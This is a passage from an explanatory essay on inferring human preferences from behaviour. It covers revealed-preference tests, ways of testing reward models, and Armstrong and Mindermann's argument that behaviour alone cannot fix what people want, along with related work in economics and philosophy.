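| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |

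In the first week, the person could have bought (2, 1) and had 1 left over, enough for another unit of the first good. They chose (1, 2) instead, which shows that they prefer it to (2, 1) if more is better. In the second week they showed the opposite. No single ranking in which more is better can explain both purchases.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions of this kind, including longer ones in which a person seems to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) explain in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a record of purchases satisfies GARP, there is a continuous, strictly increasing utility function that every purchase maximises. No such function exists if the record violates GARP. The axiom therefore captures everything that this kind of maximising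 implies about a finite list of purchases, and an analyst can test it without assuming a formula for utility.

Without the requirement that more is better, an analyst could explain any purchases by saying that the person is indifferent between everything. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) make the same point about robots in *Value Alignment Verification*, since any behaviour is rational under a reward function that is zero everywhere. Their own test, however, is meant to check, with as few questions as possible, whether a robot's behaviour is optimal under a human's reward function. A robot could pass it without anyone having tested the designer's account of how humans choose.

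Because people often violate GARP slightly, Afriat also devised an index of how serious the violations are. The analyst multiplies each budget by a number e between 0 and 1, and counts a bundle as rejected only if it fits within the smaller budget. The index is the highest e at which no contradiction remains. In the example, multiplying the budget of 5 by 0.8 gives 4, exactly the cost of the other bundle. That bundle is no longer strictly cheaper than the budget, so the index is 0.8. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, describes this as letting the consumer "waste" a fraction of their income, here 20 percent. He also calculated an index for each purchase, since a single number does not show which purchases caused the violations.

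Varian applied these measures to 38 long-term hospital patients who earned tokens and spent them on things like cigarettes, candy and milk, while the experimenters halved and doubled the prices. Nine patients violated GARP, and the lowest index was 0.81. He suggested 0.95 as a pass mark, "perhaps for sentimental reasons", and there does not seem to be a better argument for that number.

GARP can refute the claim that a person always maximises one fixed utility function. But a person with a consistent bias can still satisfy GARP. For example, a smoker who wants to quit may buy cigarettes every week without violating it. A violation can also have other explanations. The person's tastes may have changed between the two weeks, as Mises allowed, or someone may have recorded a number wrongly. The researchers who ran the hospital experiment noted that for at least five patients, an error of one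 token was enough to explain the violation.

Adding an assumption can make the test stricter. Dziewulski and colleagues describe someone who bets on two equally likely events, heads and tails. A claim that pays 1 on heads costs 2, and a claim that pays 1 on tails costs 1. The person spends 2 on the heads claim. A single purchase can't violate GARP. But for the same money they could have bought two tails claims, with the same chance of winning twice as much. If the analyst also assumes that people prefer a larger prize at the same odds, this one purchase fails the test.

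### Contradictions and noise

Fitting a formula to someone's purchases can hide the contradictions in them. Isaac gives the example of the Cobb-Douglas demand system, in which people spend a fixed share of their budget on each good. The shopper in the table spent one fifth of the budget on the first good in one week and four fifths in the other. An analyst who fits a single share will get about one half. The fitted shopper buys (2.5, 1.25) in the first week and (1.25, 2.5) in the second, which is consistent, because the analyst has treated the real shopper's contradiction as error. More generally, Crawford and De Rock (2013) point out that economic theory usually offers little guidance about the errors in statistical models of choice, and that a theory combined with suitable assumptions about them can explain any set of observations.

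The Boltzmann rule has this feature because it gives every option some chance of being chosen. A person who follows it will sometimes violate GARP by mistake, so an occasional violation does not refute it. The rule does restrict how often people make each choice, even when nobody knows the rewards. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 60 percent of the time, and B to C 60 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they must then prefer A to C about 69 percent of the time, because the odds multiply as they did in the driving game. If they prefer A to C 50 percent of the time, no set of rewards for the three answers will fit their choices.

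This version of the test can detect a model that gives each answer a reward but is based on a wrong assumption about how people compare answers. Even if the three rates fit the formula perfectly, the rewards may not reflect what people want. For example, raters may consistently prefer longer answers for no good reason.

### Predicting new people and new situations

A designer can also fit a model to some choices and use it to predict others. This test matters most when the model has many parameters. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that economists with only a few parameters to estimate do not strictly need to test their models on separate data. A large neural network trained as a reward model can memorise far more of its training data.

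How much the test shows depends on which choices the designer holds back. In Steinhardt and Evans's example of the 99 days of boring work, a system that assumes the person enjoys the work will score well if the designer holds back a random selection of days. But if a short cut to the goal becomes available, the system will wrongly predict that the person carries on with the work. Testing the system on a new situation can therefore reveal an error that testing it on more of the same days would miss. Steinhardt and Evans suggest looking for the predictions most closely tied to the reward function and concentrating on getting those right.

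Testing a model on new people shows whether it depends on the habits or noise levels of the people it was fitted to. A designer could fit β on one group of raters and predict another group's behaviour without refitting. If the predictions get much worse, the same β should not be used for everyone. But a model can predict a new group well without describing any individual in it correctly. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to polls that question different people each time. If support for a candidate rises by 2 points after a speech, 2 percent of voters may have switched to the candidate, or 6 percent may have switched to them and 4 percent away. Records that follow the same people for a long time would help, but they often have gaps. A website may record that someone read their course notes every day, but not that they passed the exam and got an internship.

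Steinhardt and Evans doubt that a more realistic model will always predict better in the end, because of what happened in language modelling. Although sentences have a tree structure according to linguistic theory, models that treated language as little more than a sequence of words predicted the next word better than models with trees built in. The structure mattered mostly in uncommon sentences, so it had little effect on the average score. A realistic model of someone's plans might predict less well than a crude one for the same reason.

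Held-out prediction can refute a model wherever people behave differently from what it predicts, but it can't separate two explanations that predict the same behaviour everywhere. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. Perhaps he denies the health risks, or thinks he would start again whatever happened. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts what he would do in a wide range of situations, including ones that never arise. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard inverse reinforcement learning would not find his true values even with unlimited data from randomly chosen hypothetical situations. People who judge that Bob is addicted use what they know about addiction as well as their record of his behaviour.

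### Would a random chooser pass?

A designer should know how easy a test is to pass before taking a pass seriously. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed running the revealed-preference test on simulated people who spend their money at random. If most of them also pass, the test has little power to detect people who do not maximise anything.

In the two-week example, a person with no preferences at all would pass the test about 89 percent of the time. Suppose they have a budget of 5 each week and spend all of it, splitting it between the two goods at random. The bundle they buy in the first week would be affordable in the second only if they spend less than a third of their budget on the first good. The bundle they buy in the second week would have been affordable in the first only if they spend less than a third on the second good. They contradict themselves only if both bundles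 are affordable in the other week, and the chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine.

A designer can fix this by collecting more choices. If the same random shopper faces each set of prices ten times, the chance of passing falls to about 3 percent. The prices also have to vary enough for the budgets to cross. If one budget can buy everything the other can, choices from them can't contradict each other. Varian's paper does not report how often random purchases would have passed in the hospital data, so the high scores are hard to interpret on their own. The fourfold range of prices probably made the test harder to pass by accident, but a simulation would have been better evidence.

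Other tests need a similar comparison. Davidson and Marschak compared their subjects' rate of cycles with that of someone answering at random. For cross-entropy, the comparison is with 0.69, the score from a coin flip. But if 90 percent of raters choose whichever answer is on the left, a coin flip is too easy to beat, and the model should have to beat a rule that always predicts the left answer.

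### How much is there to predict?

A model can have a poor score because it is wrong or because the behaviour is hard to predict. The economist Drew Fudenberg and his co-authors, in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), point out that known features predict the motion of planets very well but leave large variation in stock prices. It would be a mistake to conclude from this alone that theories of stock prices are bad. They proposed a measure called completeness, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) defines as the share of the possible reduction in prediction error that a model achieves:

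completeness = (error of a simple baseline − error of the model) / (error of the baseline − lowest achievable error)

A model that does no better than the baseline scores 0, and one that predicts as well as any model could with the same information scores 1. Nobody knows the lowest achievable error in advance, so researchers usually estimate it by training a flexible machine-learning algorithm on the same data.

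Return to the driving game. Suppose people choose the better segment 60 percent of the time when it has two more coins, and 80 percent of the time when it has four more. Both comparisons come up equally often. Here are the rates under three ways of setting β:

| | Two more coins | Four more coins |
|---|---|---|
| What people do in this example | 60% | 80% |
| Points taken at face value (β = 1) | 88% | 98% |
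| β fitted to the two-coin pairs only | 60% | 69% |
| β fitted to all the pairs | 65% | 78% |

With β fitted to all the pairs, the model's loss is about 0.590, compared with 0.693 for the coin and a lowest possible loss of 0.587. The model's completeness is therefore about 97 percent. Yet with a thousand answers to each kind of comparison, an ordinary statistical test would reject the formula. The formula is false, but a better one could improve the predictions only slightly.

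This is probably good enough if the designer wants to predict which segment people will choose. It may not be if the learner draws conclusions from the exact rates, as it had to in the earlier example where only rare mistakes could show whether a gamble was worth taking.

Completeness also depends on the information researchers record. Suppose a data set on choices between money now and money later contains only the amounts and dates. A model might predict as well as any algorithm could from those, and still fail to predict the choices of people who took the money early because their rent was due. Fudenberg and co-authors use completeness partly to distinguish a poor model from inadequate features. A low score suggests that a better model could predict more accurately from the same features. If the score is high but the errors are still large, researchers should look for new features.

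A flexible model can have high completeness because it would fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a measure of restrictiveness. Researchers generate artificial data sets that obey only basic rules, such as people preferring more money to less, and see how well the model can fit them. If it fits most of them closely, its success on real data is less impressive. A model that fits none of them is restrictive, but restrictiveness is useful only if the model also fits what people do.

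A Bradley-Terry model with a separate reward for every answer can fit any rate at which raters prefer one of two answers to the other, so data on two answers can't test it. With ten answers, there are 45 pairs but only nine independent differences in reward to adjust, so the model rules out most combinations of rates. Adding features to the reward function can restore the flexibility to fit them.

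Completeness normally uses whichever parameter values fit best, which overrates a theory that would have allowed very different results. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes an alternative that includes all the predictions a theory permits, weighted by how likely the theory makes them. Under this measure, a theory scores lower if many of its permitted parameter values would have predicted badly. If a designer says before the experiment only that β is above zero, the Bradley-Terry model allows anything from just over 50 percent to almost 100 percent for a difference of two coins. A designer who commits to a narrow range of β takes a bigger risk of being wrong, and deserves more credit if the prediction is right.

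### Asking the same question twice

Even a correct model can't predict answers that vary at random, so it helps to repeat some questions and see how often people change their answers. If a person chooses A with probability 0.6 each time, independently, they will give the same answer twice 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The best possible prediction of any single answer is right 60 percent of the time, so a model of this person shouldn't be criticised for being only 60 percent accurate.

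Repeating a question can also separate noise from disagreement. Suppose a group of raters prefers A to B 60 percent of the time. Every rater might be close to indifferent and answer noisily, or 60 percent of them might always prefer A and the other 40 percent always prefer B. A Bradley-Terry model with one reward function for the whole group fits both cases equally well. It gives A a slightly higher reward than B, even though no rater in the second case has a slight preference. When the experimenter asks again, the noisy raters will repeat their answers about half the time, and the raters with firm preferences will repeat them every time.

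People may also repeat an answer because they remember giving it. The experimenter can leave time between the repeats, or swap the positions of A and B so that the question looks different. Neither precaution would address the growing consistency that Davidson found in his later experiments. His subjects' answers were noisier in the first session than in the last, so a researcher who measured the noise in only one of those sessions would have misjudged it in the other.

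## The case that behaviour alone cannot settle what people prefer

Suppose a model passes every test because it predicts exactly what a person will do in every situation, including ones the person has never faced. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that an observer with such perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour still couldn't work out what the person wants, even by favouring simple explanations.

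### Splitting conduct into a planner and a reward

In this setting, a policy lists what a person does in every situation. A planner is a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, laziness and bias. It serves as a behavioural model, except that it gives one action for each situation, where the Boltzmann rule gives probabilities. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the person's policy, the pair (p, R) fits the person's behaviour when p(R) = π.

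Return to the person who took 50 dollars now over 60 next week. Suppose that the same person, offered 50 dollars in a year or 60 in a year and a week, waits for the 60. To keep the example small, let these two choices be the whole policy. At least four pairs fit it:

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine serving this reward picks: now or next week | What it picks: in a year, or a week later |
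|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 for whichever option the person takes, 0 for the other | 50 | 60 |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 for whichever option the person takes, 0 for the other | 60 | 50 |
| Reflex: takes the early 50 and the late 60, whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Either | Either |
| Present-biased: multiplies anything delayed by 0.7, then takes the highest | 50 for the 50 dollars, 60 for the 60 | 60 | 60 |

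Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build the first three pairs for any policy, and call these pairs degenerate. All four pairs predict the person's choices perfectly. Hardly anyone would believe that a person wants nothing, or always does the opposite of what they want, but the person's choices are no evidence against either idea.

Their first theorem generalises this by showing that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a reflex planner that ignores rewards will return the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. The person with the 50 dollars might care only about collecting bottle tops and be very bad at it. When the behavioural model is known, observing the person in enough different environments removes some of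 the remaining ambiguity. When the model is unknown, the ambiguity may remain, because the planner can be wrong in a new way in each environment.

A machine that can't tell these reward functions apart might look for a cautious course of action that does tolerably well under all of them. Tom Everitt and colleagues had shown in 2017 that a machine with an arbitrarily corrupted reward signal can't find one, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to human conduct. Regret here is the gap between the reward that the machine's own policy m earns and the most it could have earned:

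max over R of Reg(m, R) ≥ ½ × max over m′ and R of Reg(m′, R)

So whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. For example, in a single choice between two options with rewards between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret is 2, when the machine takes an option worth −1 and leaves one worth 1. A machine that always picks the 50 dollars risks that regret. If it tosses a coin instead, it earns 0 on average when it could have earned 1, a regret of 1. If it favours either option even slightly, its regret is larger than 1 under some reward function.

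Armstrong and Mindermann regard the theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. The theorem can also be understood through Bayes' rule. The likelihood of the behaviour given a reward function is a sum over all possible planners, each weighted by its prior probability, so it is undefined without those weights.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

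None of this is surprising by itself. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists still choose one, usually a simple one. One reviewer wrote in the NeurIPS conference reviews (2018) that the more original part of the paper is its argument that simplicity doesn't help here.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A string of a million nines has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A million digits from rolls of a ten-sided die almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits will reproduce them.

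Now take any pair that fits the person's conduct. A program that writes out the pair can also write out the policy if it applies the planner to the reward, which takes one more short instruction. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. In the other direction, a program for the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce each degenerate pair. For the reflex pair they are "ignore the reward and follow this policy" and a reward of zero. For the rational pair they are "give 1 to the action in this policy and 0 to the rest", plus a search for the highest reward, which is a short loop in most programming languages. The anti-rational pair adds two minus signs. Putting both directions together, with K for complexity and c for the length of the extra instructions:

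K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c

The constant c depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the pair that people would endorse and every other pair takes pages to write, and the result would fail in that language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the extra instructions are short, and acknowledge that how to define "reasonable" is an open problem.

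A second result is that opposite preferences can explain the same behaviour. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of every reward it receives and then does what p would do. For any reward function R, p applied to R then produces the same behaviour as −p applied to −R. In the money example, a present-biased planner paired with a liking for money behaves the same way as its reversed planner paired with a dislike of money. The two programs differ by little more than a couple of minus signs, so favouring the simpler one barely helps to distinguish a sensible account of what someone wants from its exact reverse.

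How much these results prove depends on how many extra bits "barely" and "almost as simple" stand for. A common simplicity prior halves the weight of an explanation for every extra bit in its program. If the minus signs add three bits, the reversed reward function still gets an eighth of the weight of the original, which is uncomfortably high for the opposite of what someone wants. But ten extra bits would divide the weight by about a thousand. So a degenerate pair could be among the simplest and still get far less weight than the right pair, if the right pair were several bits simpler.

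Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pair of planner and preferences people would find reasonable isn't the simplest one that fits the behaviour, though they label this a conjecture. A reasonable pair has to record how far the person goes wrong in each situation. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner must include the size of that effect for each product and each person. The degenerate pairs don't need this detail, because the person in them either never makes a mistake or makes the same one every time.

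People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which many people violate expected utility theory. People gave different answers, and some changed theirs after hearing an argument. A pair that matches one observer's judgement therefore includes information about that observer, which would make it longer.

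A critic can accept every formal step and still reject the conjecture. The pair that people would endorse may be very complex but still provide the shortest way to generate the person's behaviour. If one part of the brain represents goals and another searches for ways to reach them, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain both. Each degenerate pair would then consist of that program plus a little extra code. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule for inferring what people want from what they do, but physicists haven't found the final laws of nature either, and few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

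The best reply is that the endorsed pair has to specify both the conduct and which acts are mistakes. Specifying both takes a longer program unless a short rule derives the mistakes from the conduct. Nobody has found such a rule or proved that none exists. The same NeurIPS reviewer thought the submitted draft had not justified this assumption and asked for limits on the size of the constant, but found the assumption plausible after reading the explanation in the response to the reviews.

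Changing the measure of complexity doesn't obviously help. Counting running time as well as length does not rule out the reflex pair, because it takes about as long to run as the policy. Penalising only complex rewards favours the reflex pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and penalising only complex planners favours the rational pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but a person could still be modelled as a reflex machine in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the other half, with the complexity split evenly between planner and reward.

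### What a normative assumption adds

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about wants and mistakes, which "cannot be deduced exclusively from observations". Tests against behaviour can still refute a pair, just as the two choices in the table refute a constant discount rate if rewards depend only on the amount of money. But the pairs that survive all predict the same behaviour, so further tests of this kind cannot show which one correctly separates a person's wants from their mistakes.

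The assumptions can be modest. If a designer assumes that people want something and do not always act against what they want, that rules out the anti-rational and reflex pairs. To decide whether taking the early 50 dollars reflected a preference or a lapse, the designer needs another assumption, such as that a week's delay shouldn't matter more today than it will in a year.

How much an observer can learn about someone's preferences from their behaviour depends on what the observer assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that this person's average regret shrinks towards zero over time, the observer can in general discover only the person's favourite action in each situation. To learn how the other options compare, the observer needs a reason to think that the person's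 inferior choices are informative. The Boltzmann rule provides one, and under it the paper bounds the error in the whole inferred reward function, with a bound that depends on how often the person visits each situation.

Later work on reward learning has mostly accepted the argument. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites it and concludes that any method using behaviour alone must rely on strong assumptions about how rewards produce behaviour. Even researchers who learn people's biases from data usually begin with tasks where they already know what the person wants. However, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to work in economics showing that some predictions about new circumstances don't require knowing which reward function is correct, because every reward function that fits the data gives the same prediction.

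### The same problem in economics

Economists ran into a similar difficulty in judging which policies make people better off. Their usual method, which descends from Samuelson, is to assume that people choose rationally and to infer their welfare from their choices. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, argue that choices alone can't reveal welfare, even if people never make mistakes.

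Let h(x | X) be how happy a person is with option x when the menu of options is X. A rational person picks whichever x on the menu has the highest h. *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008) proves that for any record of choices, and any menu in it, some happiness function fits the whole record and makes that menu the best one to face. This is because choices only compare options within a menu. Adding 1,000 to the happiness of every option on one menu doesn't change what the person picks from it, but it makes the person much happier to have that menu.

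Suppose someone shares her money with a stranger whenever she can. Here are two sets of happiness levels that would explain it:

| | No chance to share | Shares | Could share but doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys giving | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| She gives out of guilt | 10 | 8 | 5 |

She shares in both cases, but a chance to share makes her better off in the first and worse off in the second. Asking whether she would like the chance may not tell the two cases apart. If she feels guilty about letting the stranger go without, she will feel just as guilty turning down the chance, so she will accept it and share.

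Economists normally avoid the problem by assuming that happiness with an option doesn't depend on the other options available. Kőszegi and Rabin think this assumption is often good enough, but no choice can confirm it, and it may fail when people feel envy. In experiments, most people would rather take 11 dollars and give a stranger 25 than take 10 dollars each. This choice suggests they aren't envious, but they might be happier if someone else imposed the equal split, and choose the unequal one only because they would feel worse about costing the stranger 15 dollars. In a survey by George Loewenstein and colleagues, people reported less satisfaction with settlements that gave the other side more.

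This problem matters for any system that acts on someone's behalf, because the person gets an outcome without making the choice. Assuming that people are rational would solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating wants from mistakes, but it would not solve this one.

Kőszegi and Rabin are nonetheless optimistic about what choices can reveal once an economist adds reasonable assumptions. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they describe a person who has just seen a fair coin land heads six times and can bet on the next flip. If she bets on heads and is right, she has a 55 percent chance of winning a dollar. If she bets on tails and is right, she has a 45 percent chance. Suppose she bets on tails. If she wants the dollar equally whichever way the coin lands, she must think the chance of heads is below 45 percent. After six tails, she makes the opposite bet. She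 seems to believe the gambler's fallacy, that after a run of one side the other is due.

An economist who knows that a woman expects tails after a run of heads can learn about her other tastes. Suppose she has just seen a coin land heads three times. She prefers a gamble that pays 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to one that pays 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. She gives up a piece of fruit to have the oranges on tails, which she thinks is due, so she probably likes oranges more than apples. An economist who assumed that she judged the coin correctly would struggle to explain why she wanted the smaller gamble.

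Someone could defend a bettor's rationality by saying that she enjoys betting on tails after heads. This explanation fits every bet she makes, but Kőszegi and Rabin call such preferences "wacky" and reject it because it is psychologically odd and doesn't help to explain anything else she does. That seems right, but it relies on a judgement about what people are like that doesn't come from observing her bets.

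### People read each other's wants all the time

People infer each other's wants easily, which is odd if the inference is so hard. When someone runs for a bus, misses it and swears, everyone at the stop knows what that person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that their theorem applies to human observers too. People who see the same behaviour and agree about the wants behind it must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation.

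This answer supports much of the critic's case. Anyone who can ask people for their judgements can draw on shared assumptions. Engineers already feed such judgements into a system when they label some headlines as ones that people click on but don't really want to read. The theorem explains why a machine needs these judgements, but it doesn't show that they are hard to get. However, people developed their sense of what others want in familiar circumstances, so it may be a poor guide to what someone in very unfamiliar circumstances wants. Where cultures disagree, an engineer also has to choose whose judgement to use.

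Contrary to another objection, evolution does not rule out an anti-rational planner. Natural selection acts on what animals do, and an animal that wants to starve but always does the opposite of what it wants will eat as well as any other. Biology is still relevant, because selection could favour one arrangement over the other if it took fewer of the brain's resources to run. Some researchers go further and treat biases as good uses of limited thinking power in the environments where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this approach could in principle show which planners are likely, but they think it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it assumes human goals roughly match reproductive success, when people who use contraception show that they don't.

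A similar limit applies in psychology. Experiments can show that the digits of people's social security numbers affect what they pay for wine. To call this a bias, a psychologist must assume that the digits make no difference to how much anyone should want the wine. Nobody disputes that claim, so it is easy to forget that it is an assumption.

### Speech, regret and the brain

What people say they want doesn't settle the question either, because speech is also behaviour. A complete policy already includes it, so the degenerate pairs predict that a smoker will say "I wish I could quit" as well as they predict the smoking. The smoker may like smoking and also like sympathy. Expressions of regret raise the same problem. To treat either as evidence of a mistake, an observer has to assume that people are fairly honest and know their own minds fairly well. These assumptions are reasonable, and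 most people would accept them with some exceptions, but they are still normative in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision is different, because two people can behave identically but reason differently. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with a pair of tens, which he is unlikely to hold, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and be judging by the cards, which favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that he will. Her reward functions in the two cases are exact opposites.

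Now suppose that Alice is a computer program and an observer can read the code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The code reveals which Alice this is, although the call did not. (Watching her when she knew Bob's cards would usually reveal it too, but only to an observer who already assumed a lot about how people act on their goals.)

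Reading the code works only if a variable with a name like "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. Brains don't come with labelled variables, so a neuroscientist who decides that one pattern of activity represents a goal, and another an error in pursuing it, needs grounds for those labels. Kőszegi and Rabin similarly favour using brain scans, smiles and happiness surveys, but note that any conclusion drawn from them rests on more than choices and the assumption of rationality.

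However, I would not treat this as part of the theorem, because the proofs concern a list of situations and actions that doesn't include brain activity.

The theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot settle what people prefer. The broader claim that no observation of any kind can settle it rests on the argument about labels, which is plausible but unproved.

### Theories that predict alike and advise differently

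Underdetermination is common in science, and scientists seldom worry about it. In a later post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong explains why preferences are different. He imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment could favour either theory. If the odds between them start at a thousand to one, they stay there, because each new observation is equally likely under both.

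In physics this does no harm, since an engineer can use either theory to launch a satellite and get the same orbit. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict identical behaviour forever, so observing the person will never change their relative odds. But a machine that serves the person has to act on the reward function, and the right action depends on which account is correct. In the money example, the machine should take the 50 dollars now if the rational pair is correct, but wait for the 60 if the present-biased pair is.

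A commenter on the post gives a starker example. A machine might conclude that someone who drinks coffee every morning would rather not, and drinks it only because they can't wake up without it. Another machine might conclude that people want heroin and are mistaken to avoid it, since those who try it often behave as though they want more. Each machine can predict exactly what people do now. Another comment points out that the angels would matter to someone who cared about angels. The hidden part of a theory makes a practical difference when somebody's goals refer to it, and a machine built to satisfy human preferences has such goals, because those preferences are the hidden part of its theory of humans.

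The choice of planner also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose a manipulative advertisement makes people buy a product. A machine that treats buyers as rational will infer that they like the product and may show the advertisement more. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the same behaviour also fits a different pair, in which people's wants stayed the same and the advertisement pushed them to act against those wants.

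### Inferring values from other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) is more hopeful about how much a learner can infer from limited evidence. He starts from a different gap in the data, which is that people care about many things they never have occasion to show. He would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same, because a scorpion would threaten things that nearly everyone values, such as health.

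His explanation is that people value many things as means to other things. The value of an outcome is whatever it is worth in itself, plus the difference the person expects it to make to everything else they care about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value of outcome o in itself, and Impact(o, x) is the expected value from x if o happens minus the expected value from x if it doesn't. In his example, Miriam is considering a flu vaccine. To add numbers to his example, suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0. She believes her chance of catching it is 10 percent without the vaccine and 4 percent with it, so the vaccine's impact is −4 − (−10) = 6. If the injection itself is worth −2, being vaccinated is worth −2 + 6 = 4 to her, and a learner given the value she places on having flu can predict that she will get the injection.

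A learner that sees Miriam get a flu vaccine can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and then predict that she will keep away from a colleague who has it. De Font-Reaulx argues that standard inverse reinforcement learning might instead conclude that she finds vaccination itself rewarding, which would not help it predict whether she will avoid the colleague.

All of this assumes that people are instrumentally rational, meaning that they value things as means roughly in line with what they believe those things will achieve. It also requires some knowledge of their beliefs. If Miriam thought the vaccine raised her chance of flu from 4 percent to 10, and flu were worth +100 to her, being vaccinated would again be worth 4 and she would still get the injection. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience as evidence that brains do compute expected value, which would count against a reflex planner. His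 argument shows how much a learner can infer from behaviour once it assumes a rational planner, and he doesn't intend it to prove that behaviour suffices. A rational planner is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs.

He leaves one question open, about people whose values depend on false beliefs. Suppose a smoker gets 10 units of pleasure from smoking, and serious illness is worth −100. She believes that smoking raises her risk of illness by 1 percentage point, so the formula values smoking at 10 − 1 = 9. If smoking really raises the risk by 30 points, the formula gives 10 − 30 = −20. Even if a learner modelled her tastes and beliefs perfectly, someone would still have to decide which of the two values it should act on.

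## The case that behaviour is the wrong standard

In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in what they do, from their true preferences. Manifest preferences may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He thought only true preferences should count in judging what is good for people. The smoker who underestimates her risk acts as if smoking were worth 9 to her, but with accurate beliefs she would value it at −20. On his view, a machine acting for her should use −20.

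On this view, a close match with someone's behaviour can count against a reward function. A learner that assumes the smoker has accurate beliefs and chooses rationally can predict her smoking only by giving it a positive value, and it would be a mistake to act on that value. With the right value, the learner would keep wrongly predicting that she quits.

Harsanyi also excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. This exclusion rests on a moral judgement about which preferences deserve weight, rather than on correcting mistakes, because a well-informed sadist may be making none. No observation of the sadist could confirm that judgement.

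### Choosing what one does not want

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued in "Rational Fools" (1977) that people sometimes knowingly choose what is worse for themselves. He called this commitment. Someone who tries to stop torture because the thought of it makes them ill acts from sympathy, and is better off if they succeed. Someone acts from commitment if the torture doesn't make them feel worse but they try to stop it because they think it is wrong.

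Sen retells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is angry when he takes the large one. The first boy says he would have taken the small one himself, and the second replies that the small one is what he got. The first boy's anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple out of good manners, not because he wanted it. A learner that had only seen him take small apples would keep giving him small ones.

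Sen's second argument, in "Internal Consistency of Choice" (1993), is that how someone chooses between two options can depend on what else is on offer. A dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken one if there had been two. Suppose she leaves the last apple 90 percent of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule, the odds of taking nothing rather than a given apple stay at 9 to 1 when an equally good second apple is added. The rule therefore predicts that she will still take nothing about 82 percent of the time, whereas a polite guest who likes apples will usually take one. An extra option can also carry information. A person might accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but go home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine.

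A defender of consistency can say that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different options. The guest's choices are then consistent, but the observer had to know about table manners to describe the options this way. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's aims or the norms they follow. This is a strong objection to reading preferences directly from a list of choices, as Samuelson first hoped to do. It is weaker against a learner that also records how many apples are in the bowl, since that learner could at least discover the pattern.

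People can fail to choose what they want. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a task in which children point to one of two trays of treats, knowing that they will get the other one. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and so receive two. The experimenters did not report how the children felt, but it would be odd to conclude that they preferred fewer treats.

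### Correcting choices for error

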